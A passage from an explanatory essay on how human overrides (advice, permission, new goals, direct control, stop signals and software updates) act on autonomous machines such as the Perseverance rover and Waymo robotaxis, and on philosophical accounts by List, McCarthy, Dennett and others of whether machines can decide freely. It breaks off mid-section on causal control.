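# Human override of autonomous machines and the machine's freedom to decide

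## What happens when a human overrides an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine, such as a rover on another planet or a driverless taxi, uses its own sensing and computation to select its actions, without a person choosing each one. A human override blocks the machine's choice or replaces it with a person's command. An engineer may send a new route, a remote operator may tell a car to stop, or a police officer may get in and drive the car away. These cases raise an engineering question about what the command does inside the machine, and a philosophical question about whether the machine had any freedom to decide before the command overrode it.

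Standard definitions of autonomy differ on whether a human override suspends it. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals while operating independently of external control. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defined it in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries", according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). Under NASA's definition, a person who takes over the steering suspends the machine's autonomy during the takeover. Under the Board's definition, the takeover may be part of the delegation, since whoever delegates a decision also sets its boundaries.

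The examples here are NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, and a robotaxi described in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The robotaxi approaches a construction site where the traffic cones are in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they close.

The two cases differ in how far the machine is from its operators. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far, so nobody can steer the rover with a joystick. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between the company's cars and its American operations centres. A person could in principle steer a car over such a link, so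 whether companies allow it is a design choice.

### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Both machines repeat the same cycle: they sense their surroundings, select an action, carry it out and sense again. The result of each action returns to the machine as new input, which is called feedback. The cycle is older than computers. Wheeler, a philosopher who considers control the central notion in machine autonomy, points to the Watt governor, a device with two weights that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

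A governor has one response to each speed and compares no alternatives. The Defense Science Board would call it automated rather than autonomous, because its rules permit no deviation. Perseverance does more between sensing and acting. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'* (2021) describes how the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map from camera images, identifies hazards and plans a route around them. While driving, the rover takes more pictures and compares them to check that it has moved the expected distance, a form of feedback that engineers call visual odometry. JPL's reconstruction of a drive in December 2025 shows the paths the rover was comparing as black lines spreading out ahead of it.

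A machine's decision process turns sensor data, stored knowledge and goals into a choice of action. The policy is the rule that this process follows, whether programmers wrote it or the machine learned it from data. A goal is a result that the machine has to bring about, such as arriving at a certain spot. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, treats every autonomous system as a control system and defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, by whatever means. A command is an instruction that some part of the machine carries out. "Go to that ridge" and "turn the left front wheel by ten degrees" are both commands, but they enter the control loop at different places.

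A little notation makes the places visible. Let *x* be the machine's estimate of its situation, *g* its goal, *A* the set of actions open to it, and π its policy. The action that the machine selects is then

*a* = π(*x*, *g*), where *a* belongs to *A*.

A person who wants to change what the machine does can work on any of these terms.

### Six kinds of intervention

Supplying information changes *x*. At the construction site, the Waymo car sends a question to a human agent, who checks the camera feeds and confirms which lane the cones close. The software adds the answer to its other data and keeps driving, but it may still stop the car if it rates that as the safest course. Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, restricts its remote staff to giving information and advice.

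Senator Edward J. Markey had sent the same questions to six other companies, and their replies show how much practice varies. Waymo's reply describes a case in which an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because its sensors detected a cyclist about to enter it. In another case, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

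Granting or refusing permission changes *A*. According to Motional's reply, a Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends a proposed plan to its remote centre, where an agent may approve the plan or suggest another. At May Mobility, remote agents can approve manoeuvres that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A refusal removes the proposed manoeuvre from the software's options, and the software chooses among the rest, including waiting.

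Setting a new goal changes *g*. This is how people ordinarily direct rovers on Mars. Planners on Earth mark waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. When the team wants the rover to cover distance, it specifies stops along the route and lets the rover choose how to reach them, a team member explained in JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Is Breaking Records*. For two drives in December 2025, a generative AI model produced the waypoints rather than a person, and engineers checked the resulting commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

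A human who commands the motors directly sets the action *a*, so the output of the policy π has no effect for the moment. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Tesla's remote operators can also drive a car, but only as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive at up to 10 miles per hour once the car's own system has granted access. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

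A stop signal is an override that ends or suspends the machine's action *a* without choosing another course for it. For example, Motional's agents may direct a car to stop near an emergency scene while they assess it. The car's software carries out the stop, so this kind of signal depends on the software responding to it, whereas a switch that cut power to the motors would work without the software.

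Changing the program alters π itself. In the autumn of 2021 the Perseverance team loaded a new version of the rover's flight software, as Muszynski (2021), in *New software, new drill target, and an existential question*, recounted. Nothing need happen to the machine's motion at that moment. The effect comes later, when the same situation and the same goal produce a different action. Other interventions can feed into this one: Motional says that path plans which its agents have reviewed can become training data, so that a piece of advice about one blocked lane may shape what the cars do at many others. (Tesla's operators can also reboot a car's systems, which restarts the program without rewriting it.)

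### Remote control and remote assistance

Engineers also sort interventions by who performs the task. In remote control, a distant person continuously steers the machine while receiving feedback from it; for road vehicles, this is usually called remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the machine information, advice or permission, but the machine keeps performing the task itself. AVSC (2023), a consortium that writes best practices for the industry, describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

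The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) illustrates the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a passing manoeuvre. In remote driving, a distant person steers the car through the manoeuvre, whereas in remote assistance the person sends instructions and the car carries it out on its own. The distinction affects where engineers place the car on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. A level 4 car performs the whole driving task under set conditions with nobody on standby. Bogdoll (2021) points out that such a car stays at level 4 while it receives remote assistance, but falls to level 1 or 2, which cover only driver support, if it needs remote driving to recover.

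These two terms do not match the six kinds of intervention exactly. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, but allows assistance to include revised goals. BSI records that an earlier edition of the vocabulary gave a remote driver the authority to overrule the automated system, which is an override in the full sense. But an agent who refuses a car permission also overrides it, by blocking its choice without touching the steering. The rover's drivers sometimes give detailed commands that set exactly where it turns and which rocks it avoids, but this is not remote control, because they write the commands in advance and get no feedback while the rover moves. The industry's use of the labels is also disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's assistants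 are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

### Two senses of "freedom to decide"

Waymo writes that its system "can decide to use or reject" an agent's advice. This is a claim about authority, since people at the company have given the car's software the last word on the manoeuvre. The software has freedom in the Defense Science Board's sense. Someone hands over a decision within limits, and can widen the limits, narrow them or take the decision back. Such freedom always comes with a supervisor. The Board had already stressed in a 2012 report that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", a line that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

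When philosophers ask whether an agent decides freely, they usually mean whether it has free will, and they disagree about what that requires. Some hold that nobody acts freely if earlier events fixed the action. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected that condition. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) described free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, in *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, he called it "the moral competence of an autonomous agent" and added that autonomy has many degrees. Moral competence requires much more than permission to choose a lane, and a mission team or car company can't give it to a machine by approving a procedure.

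Curiosity, the rover that preceded Perseverance, had the equipment to choose its own path but not the authority to use it, because the people in charge could not rely on the result. It carried an earlier version of AutoNav. Early in its mission, small, sharp rocks began to punch holes in its wheels, and the software did not steer around them. Jennifer Trosper, who managed the Perseverance project and had worked on all of NASA's rovers, said that Curiosity "couldn't AutoNav" for that reason.

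Whether the rover lost any free will when it lost that authority depends on one's view of free will. A philosopher who thinks no machine has free will must say there was none to lose. One who accepts degrees of self-control might credit Curiosity with a small amount, and would then have to ask whether an unused ability is still an ability. The wheel damage and the team's response don't show which view is right, and handing the authority back wouldn't either. Who has authority over a machine is a separate question from whether it has free will, so it is a mistake to infer that a machine was never free because its operators took over, or that it has a will of its own because its software is allowed to refuse advice.

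### The question about the six interventions

Muszynski, who operated spacecraft at JPL for seven years, asked who controls a Mars rover. He considered the person who sends the commands, the scientist who wrote them in plain text, the engineer who converted them into a binary file, the onboard automation, and the developer of the algorithms. His answer was "All of us are, and none of us are." That seems right for a mission with thousands of staff, but it is too coarse to describe control over a single command.

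In a single intervention, a person's input may replace the machine's decision, narrow it, or leave it intact. It replaces the decision if the action no longer depends on what the policy selects. It narrows the decision if it removes some options and leaves the policy to select among the rest. It leaves the decision intact if it only gives the policy new input. These distinctions primarily concern delegated authority, and drawing conclusions about free will from them requires a further argument about what free will is.

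Some interventions seem easy to classify by how much they leave the machine to decide. The officer in Austin replaced the car's decision, a refused lane change narrows it, and an answer about traffic cones seems to leave it intact. The school bus case casts doubt on even that last classification, since the car kept its formal authority and still did the wrong thing because of what a person told it. A new program is harder to classify, because the machine still decides, but by a rule that someone has just changed. Goals are also hard to classify, because the same kind of intervention can leave the machine many choices or almost none. A rover given a waypoint 100 metres away can choose among many routes, but waypoints a wheel's width apart would leave it almost no choice.

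## Can a machine be free to decide at all?

An override can take free will away from a machine only if the machine had some. Many people would say that no machine has free will because computer programs are deterministic, meaning that the same program, starting in the same state with the same inputs, always produces the same output. If a rover's software received the same images and waypoint twice, it would plan the same route both times, and it is hard to see in what sense it could have chosen another.

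### Compatibilism

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one. In a common version, an action is free when it results from the agent's own decision processes, even if those processes are deterministic. Some compatibilists add that "she could have done otherwise" just means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to, which can be true in a deterministic world. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) wrote in *Free Will - Even for Robots* that AI depends on a compatibilist view.

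The opposing argument, that an action isn't free if earlier events determined it, applies to people too. Dennett pointed out that a human being consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mechanical parts rule out free will in a rover, they rule it out in the rover's drivers too. Some philosophers accept that nobody has free will. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines.

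Adding a random element would not help either. A programmer could make a rover indeterministic by adding a device that occasionally picks a route by chance, but the rover would have no more control over where it went. Farnsworth (2017) notes in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* that most philosophers regard randomness as the opposite of self-determination. So whether a program is deterministic does not settle whether the machine has free will. Compatibilism removes one objection to free will in machines, but since even toasters are deterministic, it does not establish which machines have it.

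### List's three conditions

List proposes three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will in people, animals and machines.

- **Intentional agency:** the entity pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states.
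- **Alternative possibilities:** the entity has different courses of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** the entity's beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does. Without them the action would not have occurred, and with them it would also occur in similar circumstances.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not. Even compatibilists disagree about the second condition. Dennett sometimes argued that free will doesn't need alternatives, citing Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly said he could do no other. Dennett thought it was enough that the act was Luther's own. List replies that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

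To find out whether a machine meets the conditions, List adapts Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything that people can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system by definition. List treats successful prediction as evidence that something is an intentional system, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. The stance is easy to apply to a rover, with its terrain map as a belief and its waypoint as a desire. This does not show that the rover needs to be described that way, and List's answer on the chess program depends on whether such a description is needed.

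List argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires assumes that an agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals and picks one. When people ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it drove on rather than stopping, and the question makes little sense unless stopping was an option.

### Choice above deterministic hardware

List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes a system. This is his answer to the critic who says that stopping was never really an option, because the state of the car's circuits had already excluded it. Let *m* be the complete state of a machine's hardware, and let *M* be a coarser description of the same machine in terms of its beliefs and goals. Many different hardware states fit the same *M*. Suppose *m*₁ and *m*₂ both fit it, but *m*₁ leads to a left turn and *m*₂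 to a right turn. *M* then permits both turns, although each hardware state permits only one.

A rover's software might score two routes around a rock as equal and break the tie with the last digit of its clock. A higher-level description, which covers only what the rover detects and where it has to go, leaves both routes open. A lower-level description of all its electronics, including the clock, leaves only one. A system can therefore be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the higher one. List holds that free will belongs to the higher level, so the alternatives that matter are those at that level.

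The coarser description may leave two routes open only because it omits the clock. McCarthy described a similar case without drawing List's conclusion. A human chess player may be able to predict only that a program will make one of two moves, while someone who ran the same program on another computer would know which. McCarthy called the player's model a nondeterministic approximation. List would reply that we have reason to believe in the alternatives if the best explanation of a system treats it as choosing between them, just as the success of physics gives us reason to believe in gravity. The argument therefore depends on how far one trusts explanations to reveal what is real. Someone who thinks that omitting details from a description cannot create a genuine possibility has no reason to accept it.

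### The chess program and the thermostat

If choosing the best-scoring option is enough for freedom, very simple devices seem to qualify. *A reader asks a question about free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) argued against compatibilists that their view would give free will to computers, robots and perhaps thermostats, and that any line drawn between "response devices" would be arbitrary.

List would ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than an account that doesn't involve choice. He describes a chess computer as considering every move the rules permit and picking the one that scores best on some objective function, which looks like choice. But one can also describe it as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns each position a unique successor. That description includes no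 agent, options or goals, and it seems to explain the moves equally well. Similarly, one can describe a thermostat as "believing" that a room is too cold or simply as a mechanical switch. Treating people as choosing agents often does explain their behaviour better, and the same might be true of an AI system so complex that no other explanation was feasible in practice.

List concedes in a footnote that the chess case may be less clear-cut. If stating the rule that leads from one position to the next requires the objective function, the description is still in terms of choice.

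Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, denies that mechanical explanations of behaviour compete with explanations by reasons. He counts behaviour as action if it has a mechanical explanation and one can also reasonably explain it by the agent's own reasons. He imagines a household robot whose owner knows its program well enough to deduce everything it does. When the owner asks why it left the dishes unwashed, the robot answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. If such exchanges work routinely, the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent, however predictable it is.

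### McCarthy's degrees of free will

McCarthy treated free will as a matter of degree. In 2000 he wrote that an ordinary car has none, a chess program has a minimal kind, and a human being has a lot. He wanted to know which aspects of free will would make robots more useful.

He separated having choices from knowing that one has them. The choices of an agent *P* in a situation *s* are the results it can achieve there:

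Poss(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | Can(*P*, *x*, *s*)}.

In the most important case, this set of choices depends on the agent's place in the world rather than on its internal structure, an idea based on a formal definition of "can" from his earlier work with Patrick Hayes. But the agent does need internal structure to know about the set. A typical chess program has a large set of choices and knows little about it. It lists the legal moves, scores them one at a time and plays the best. A human player also looks at the set as a whole, and may notice that a position is "cramped", with few moves that avoid disaster. A robot with that sort of knowledge could conclude that it has too few options now and arrange to have more next time.

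McCarthy thought that even this knowledge could be very simple. His minimal case is the thought "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. He expressed it in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, where Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in *s*. Slightly simplified, two rules do most of the work:

Possible(*a*, *s*) → Can(Result(*a*, *s*), *s*)

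Can(Result(*a*, *s*), *s*) ∧ Result(*b*, *s*) < Result(*a*, *s*) → ¬WillDo(*b*, *s*)

Under the first rule, the agent can achieve whatever follows from a possible action. Under the second, it won't do *b* if it can achieve something better by doing *a* (the sign < means "is less good than"). Suppose a rover can pass a rock on the left or on the right, and going right is worse. The rover can derive from the first rule that it can go right, and from the second that it won't. McCarthy offered this example, which involves nothing complex or random, against the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had tied free action to complexity.

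McCarthy grants a chess program a little free will, while List grants it none, because McCarthy's criterion is that the program considers alternatives. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) specified that one part of the mechanism computes possible actions and their consequences, and another part selects the action with the preferred result. Whether a system works like this depends on its internal structure and not only on its behaviour. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has this simple free will, but one that looks up every position in a table doesn't, even if it plays exactly the same game. On this view almost no animal behaviour is free, since a frog that sees a fly probably just reacts.

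List asks how best to explain a system's behaviour from outside, and he sees no need to describe it as choosing if a simple rule explains what it does. His test and McCarthy's can rank driving software in opposite orders. One car's software might compare several paths before it moves, while another's large neural network turns camera images straight into steering. The first car does better on McCarthy's test because the second only reacts. The second could do better on List's if its network is too complicated for any mechanical explanation and a description in terms of goals explains its driving well.

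### Views that ask for more

Farnsworth, a biologist, argues that neither comparing moves nor resisting simple explanation is enough for free will. It also requires a definite self, whose boundary he defines by organisation and control rather than by a casing or skin. The agent must be what he calls a "Kantian whole", a system of parts whose existence depends on the whole, such as a bacterial cell that builds its own components. Its goals must also come from within. A robot on another planet may be physically independent, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goals, so it remains an extension of them, like a sophisticated hammer. Farnsworth writes that a Mars rover together with its design team seems to meet this closure condition, but the rover alone does not.

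Farnsworth sets this requirement partly to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that a free agent would have to be the cause of itself. List doesn't discuss self-construction directly, but he rejects the demand behind it, because if free will required control over everything that formed one's character and preferences, no human would have it and courts could hold nobody responsible. The closure condition also may not exclude machines for good. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, writing as eschwitz, describes a robot that continually monitors and replaces its own corroding shell, and suggests that even a desktop computer could arguably count as minimally self-maintaining. Farnsworth, however, requires an agent to build itself, which is more than maintaining itself.

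List says that Krausová and Hazan connect free will with unpredictability, and he rejects the connection. He gives the example of his own dislike of alcohol, which leads him to order a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict the order because they know his reasons, but it is still his choice.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, the computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) define free will as the ability to violate physics, so by their definition no animal or machine has it. But a machine can have a justified belief in its own free will, because computation takes time. While it works out which chess move is best, it knows that it has options and that it will take whichever it judges best, but it doesn't yet know which that is. Blum and Blum call choosing between such options the "exercise" of free will, and they say that machines of the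 kind they describe can do it. This is close to what McCarthy meant by free will, so part of this disagreement is about how to define the term.

In a passage that List quotes, the philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that robots act only within collaborations in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't go anywhere until someone gives it a destination. List replies that a machine may exercise free will while it is choosing and lie dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone with a long-term order to watch a coastline, which responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His reply deals well enough with who starts the activity but less well with supervision, since the drone's commanders could presumably recall it at any moment.

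### Agents built on language models

Martela (2025), a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, makes the most confident claim that existing machines have free will. *Artificial intelligence and free will* considers agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. Such an agent sets its own goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics in response to feedback. Martela applies conditions like List's and concludes that these agents have "functional free will". His two examples, according to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft.

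List finds this broadly consistent with his own approach but does not claim that any current system has free will. He also objects to the distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is lesser. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that could be superior. Martela's approach has another weakness if McCarthy was right about the lookup table. It relies on Dennett's stance, which is based on an agent's observable behavior, and two programs can behave identically while only one of them weighs alternatives.

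Martela's version of causal control also bears on override because, as ZME Science reports it, an agent's own states or intentions must cause its actions, and the actions must be neither random nor "externally coerced". *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of free will, which is an agent's ability to choose for itself from alternatives that it has assembled itself, "without interference from other agents". Burgess works in Promise Theory, which models people and machines as agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. An agent can listen to others' input and still meet this definition of free will, so a Waymo car that receives advice about traffic cones could keep its free will in Burgess's sense, but one that a police officer drives away could not.

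Burgess defines free will so that any override that counts as interference removes it. The difficulty is deciding what counts as interference. The definition leaves unclear, for example, whether refusing a car permission for a manoeuvre is interference or only input. Burgess makes no large claims for machine freedom. He thinks that what people experience as free will is probably an illusion produced by complexity.

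### What a sceptic can still ask

Even someone who denies that any machine has free will can ask whether a human command replaced a car's decision or only narrowed its options. McCarthy drew a similar distinction when he remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

Blum and Blum hold that nothing has free will, but they say a machine that acts under threat of something terrible still decides autonomously, because it decides on the basis of what it knows. It doesn't decide autonomously when an external operator controls its decisions so that it cannot do otherwise. In their model, many processors compete to put information before the whole system. An engineer could build in an override by adding a processor whose messages carry infinite weight and therefore always win. They compare the effect to Robby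 the Robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who has a kind of seizure whenever he tries to do something forbidden.

If Farnsworth's scepticism is right, the only candidate for a self is the rover together with the people who designed it. An override by those people would then come from inside that self, with one part overruling another.

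## How can outside control be told apart from a machine's own decision?

Every movement of a machine has causes outside it. A rover's movements, for example, depend on the software programmers wrote, the goal a mission team set, and the light that reaches its cameras from a rock. If outside causes amounted to outside control, no machine or person would ever decide anything. A test for outside control therefore needs a narrower criterion than outside causation.

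### Causing and controlling

Dennett used ballistic trajectories and remote control to argue that causation and control are different things. Someone who fires a bullet causes it to land where it does but can't control it once it leaves the barrel. If the target moves, the bullet still goes to the old place. A guided missile can change course in flight because someone or something keeps comparing its position with the target's and correcting the difference. Unlike causation, this kind of control needs feedback and a way to act on it.

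Dennett describes autonomy as local rather than remote control. A pilot who steers a missile over a video link controls it remotely. If the missile carries its own seeker and adjusts its own fins, the control is local, even though the launch crew caused the flight.

With the philosopher Keith Frankish, Dennett developed this idea into a thought experiment. A pilot first flies a drone from a control panel, and the drone becomes autonomous as the pilot's functions are moved on board step by step. The panel resembles the Cartesian Theatre, Dennett's name for a picture of the mind that he had attacked at length in his book *Consciousness Explained*. In that picture, an inner witness sits in the head, watches a screen and pushes buttons to move the body. Dennett held that people have no such witness, but a piloted drone has one on the ground. To make the drone autonomous, its designers have to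 distribute the pilot's work among many simple parts rather than install a miniature pilot.

Bortolotti (2019), in *growing autonomy 2*, reported the stages of a drone's development that Dennett and Frankish described at a symposium in Reading. The drone first gets sensors, a hierarchy of feature detectors and a set of controllers whose outputs compete for its motors. Engineers send it out, review its performance and tune it. This "Recogniser" can identify many things but cannot learn new recognition skills. The "Regulator" can, because it generates new detectors and controllers and monitors its own responses. The "Reporter" is more complex, and the "Ruminator" that follows it interprets signals that it has generated itself and so represents its own picture of the world.

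The point at which remote control becomes autonomy is hard to identify. A drone might keep itself level and avoid trees while a pilot chooses its destination. This suggests asking who or what controls each task, rather than whether the whole machine is autonomous.

Whether control is local depends less on where the hardware is than on which process uses the feedback to select the action. A drone that carries a recorded list of rudder movements has everything on board, but it would follow them even if they led into a wall. A delivery robot might run its route planner on a server across town without anyone there steering it.

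An action is externally determined if it depends on an outside signal and would have been the same whatever the machine had decided. It is internally determined if it depends on the machine's own decision process and would have been different if that process had reached a different decision.

### What a component can bring about

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the word "can" an exact meaning that helps separate a machine's abilities from its choices. They represented the world as a system of finite automata, simple components that send each other signals. The signals a component sends depend on its state, and its next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. McCarthy chose such systems because nothing could be more deterministic.

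To find out what a component *p* can do in a situation *s*, one disconnects its output lines and replaces them with inputs from outside the system. Then

can(*p*, *c*, *s*)

is true if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually bring about the condition *c*. It makes no difference which signals *p* would actually have sent.

McCarthy's example has three components with states *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the signals they send, the rules are:

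*a*₁(*t*+1) = *a*₁(*t*) + *y*₂(*t*)

*a*₂(*t*+1) = *a*₂(*t*) + *y*₁(*t*) + 2*y*₃(*t*)

*a*₃(*t*+1) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise *a*₃(*t*) + 1

*y*₁(*t*) = 2 if *a*₁(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1

*y*₂(*t*) = 1

*y*₃(*t*) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1

All three components start in state 0. At time 0, component 1 sends 2 and component 3 sends 0, so at time 1 component 2 is in state 0 + 2 + (2 × 0) = 2. From then on component 1 sends 1 at every step, and component 2 moves to 3, 4, 5 and so on, without ever being in state 1.

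Component 1 *can* put component 2 in state 1, but it won't, because it sends a 2 at time 0. If one cuts component 1's output line and feeds in a 1 at time 0 instead, component 2 goes to state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Component 3 cannot put component 2 in state 1. Component 1 is still sending its 2 and all signals are natural numbers, so component 2 reaches at least state 2 at time 1 whatever arrives on component 3's line, and its state can never decrease after that.

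McCarthy used the same representation to define causes. A component caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented that condition. By this test, component 1 caused component 2 to be in state 2 at time 1. Component 3 also caused it, because component 2 would have gone to state 4 if component 3 had sent 1 instead of 0. Yet component 3 controls nothing, since it always stays in state 0 and sends only 0. This is a very simple case of Dennett's distinction between causing something and controlling it.

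McCarthy did not apply his definition to overrides, but an operator who takes over a machine's steering physically replaces the machine's output signals, which the definition does only hypothetically. Suppose an operator seizes component 1's output line and sends a 1 at time 0. What component 1 can do, in McCarthy's sense, is unchanged, because the definition never depended on how component 1 selects its signals. But component 1's state no longer determines the outcome, since component 2 goes where the operator's signal sends it whether that state is 0 or 7. McCarthy's "can" is therefore not enough to identify an override, and we also have to check whether the outcome still varies with the component's state.

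*Agency in Physics* (2020) presents a similar idea, that the agent in any account is the system whose physical links the account leaves out. A physicist may write that an agent compresses a gas by pushing a piston, but wind pushing on a mass of air would compress it just as well, and "if an agent pushes" means only "if something pushes". McCarthy's cut line likewise leaves out whatever makes component 1 send a 2. The engineer's account of an override usually leaves out whatever makes the operator send a 1, so the operator now appears as the agent.

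McCarthy also gave two definitions of "can" for systems that receive outside inputs. Under the stricter one, a component can achieve a result only if a single fixed sequence of outputs achieves it whatever the inputs are. Under the looser one, the outputs may depend on what the component receives, so the component can achieve a result if some device in its place would achieve it for every input. These definitions give a way to distinguish informing a machine from blocking it. Suppose a landslide has closed either the left or the right side of a rock, and an outside signal indicates to a rover which side is closed. No fixed sequence of movements gets the rover past in both cases, but a device that used the signal would get past, so the rover can pass only in the looser sense. If the signal may instead be a command that locks the wheels, no device in place of the rover's planner could guarantee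 to pass, so the rover cannot pass in either sense.

### Where to make the cut

What a component can do depends on where one cuts the connection. McCarthy showed this by imagining a person as a set of nested components. If one cuts at the joints, the definition gives sensible answers to questions such as whether the person can fit through a hole. But it also implies that the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it.

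If the cut is moved inward, to the nerve signals that reach the muscles, what the person can do is limited by his muscles. He can no longer jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned, because the right nerve signals would make his muscles ride it. McCarthy then imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge. With the cut between this organ and the rest of the brain, the person cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

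Even this cut doesn't capture a remark like "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings." One could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until people can do only what they actually do, which would make the word superfluous. McCarthy thought that several of these notions were useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. In a letter to Don Perlis, *Free will and determinism* (1984), he conceded that his paper with Hayes had not made this variety clear enough.

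The same choice arises with a driverless car. A remote driver's commands enter between the car's planner, the software that selects its route, and its motors. If one cuts the line on the motor side of that junction, the car can still turn left, since the right signals to the motors would turn it. If one cuts it on the planner side, the planner cannot turn the car left, because its signals don't get through. Both answers are correct, but they are about different components.

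A new destination enters earlier, before the planner. The planner stays connected to the motors, so a cut at its output shows no loss. The loss would appear only at a component that chose destinations, which a robotaxi may not have. We therefore need to specify which part of the machine we mean when we ask what an override prevented "the machine" from doing.

Dividing the world into components is also a choice. McCarthy imagined two Martians observing a meeting. One sees a group of people, while the other treats all the heads as one component and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but not with their bodies. McCarthy supported the first Martian's view with a counting argument. Few systems divide into parts that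 exchange few signals, so very few divide that way in two really different ways.

During a remote takeover, this argument might favour grouping the operator with the wheels. The operator sends the wheels steering commands while the planner sends them nothing, so a Martian could reasonably treat the operator and the wheels as one system. When the session ends, the operator turns to another car, and the planner and the wheels start interacting again. The ordinary boundary, which groups the planner with the wheels, is therefore clearly better over a whole day, though it may not be during a thirty-second takeover.

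In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) go further than McCarthy. They argue that whether a system is the source of its own action depends on an arbitrary choice of causal variables, and that one plausible choice can identify an agent where another doesn't. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. It instead ranks systems in three ordered classes by how they process information, and ascribes agency only to those capable of the highest class of processing.

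This dispute matters less for overrides than it might seem. An investigator decides which question to ask by choosing the variables, for example the planner's output and the angle of the wheels, but whether one varies with the other is a matter of fact.

The choice of what counts as the machine limits attempts to measure how much of an action comes from inside it. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) presents a way to quantify the causal chain behind the actions of small simulated agents. Its calculations start from a set of nodes that the researchers chose in advance as the agent. The paper acknowledges that a more fundamental account would have to find this set, perhaps by looking for a system that defines and maintains its own causal borders.

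### The car at the blocked lane

The third of List's conditions for free will is causal control. A mental state meets this condition if the action would not happen without it, and would still happen with it if the circumstances were slightly different.

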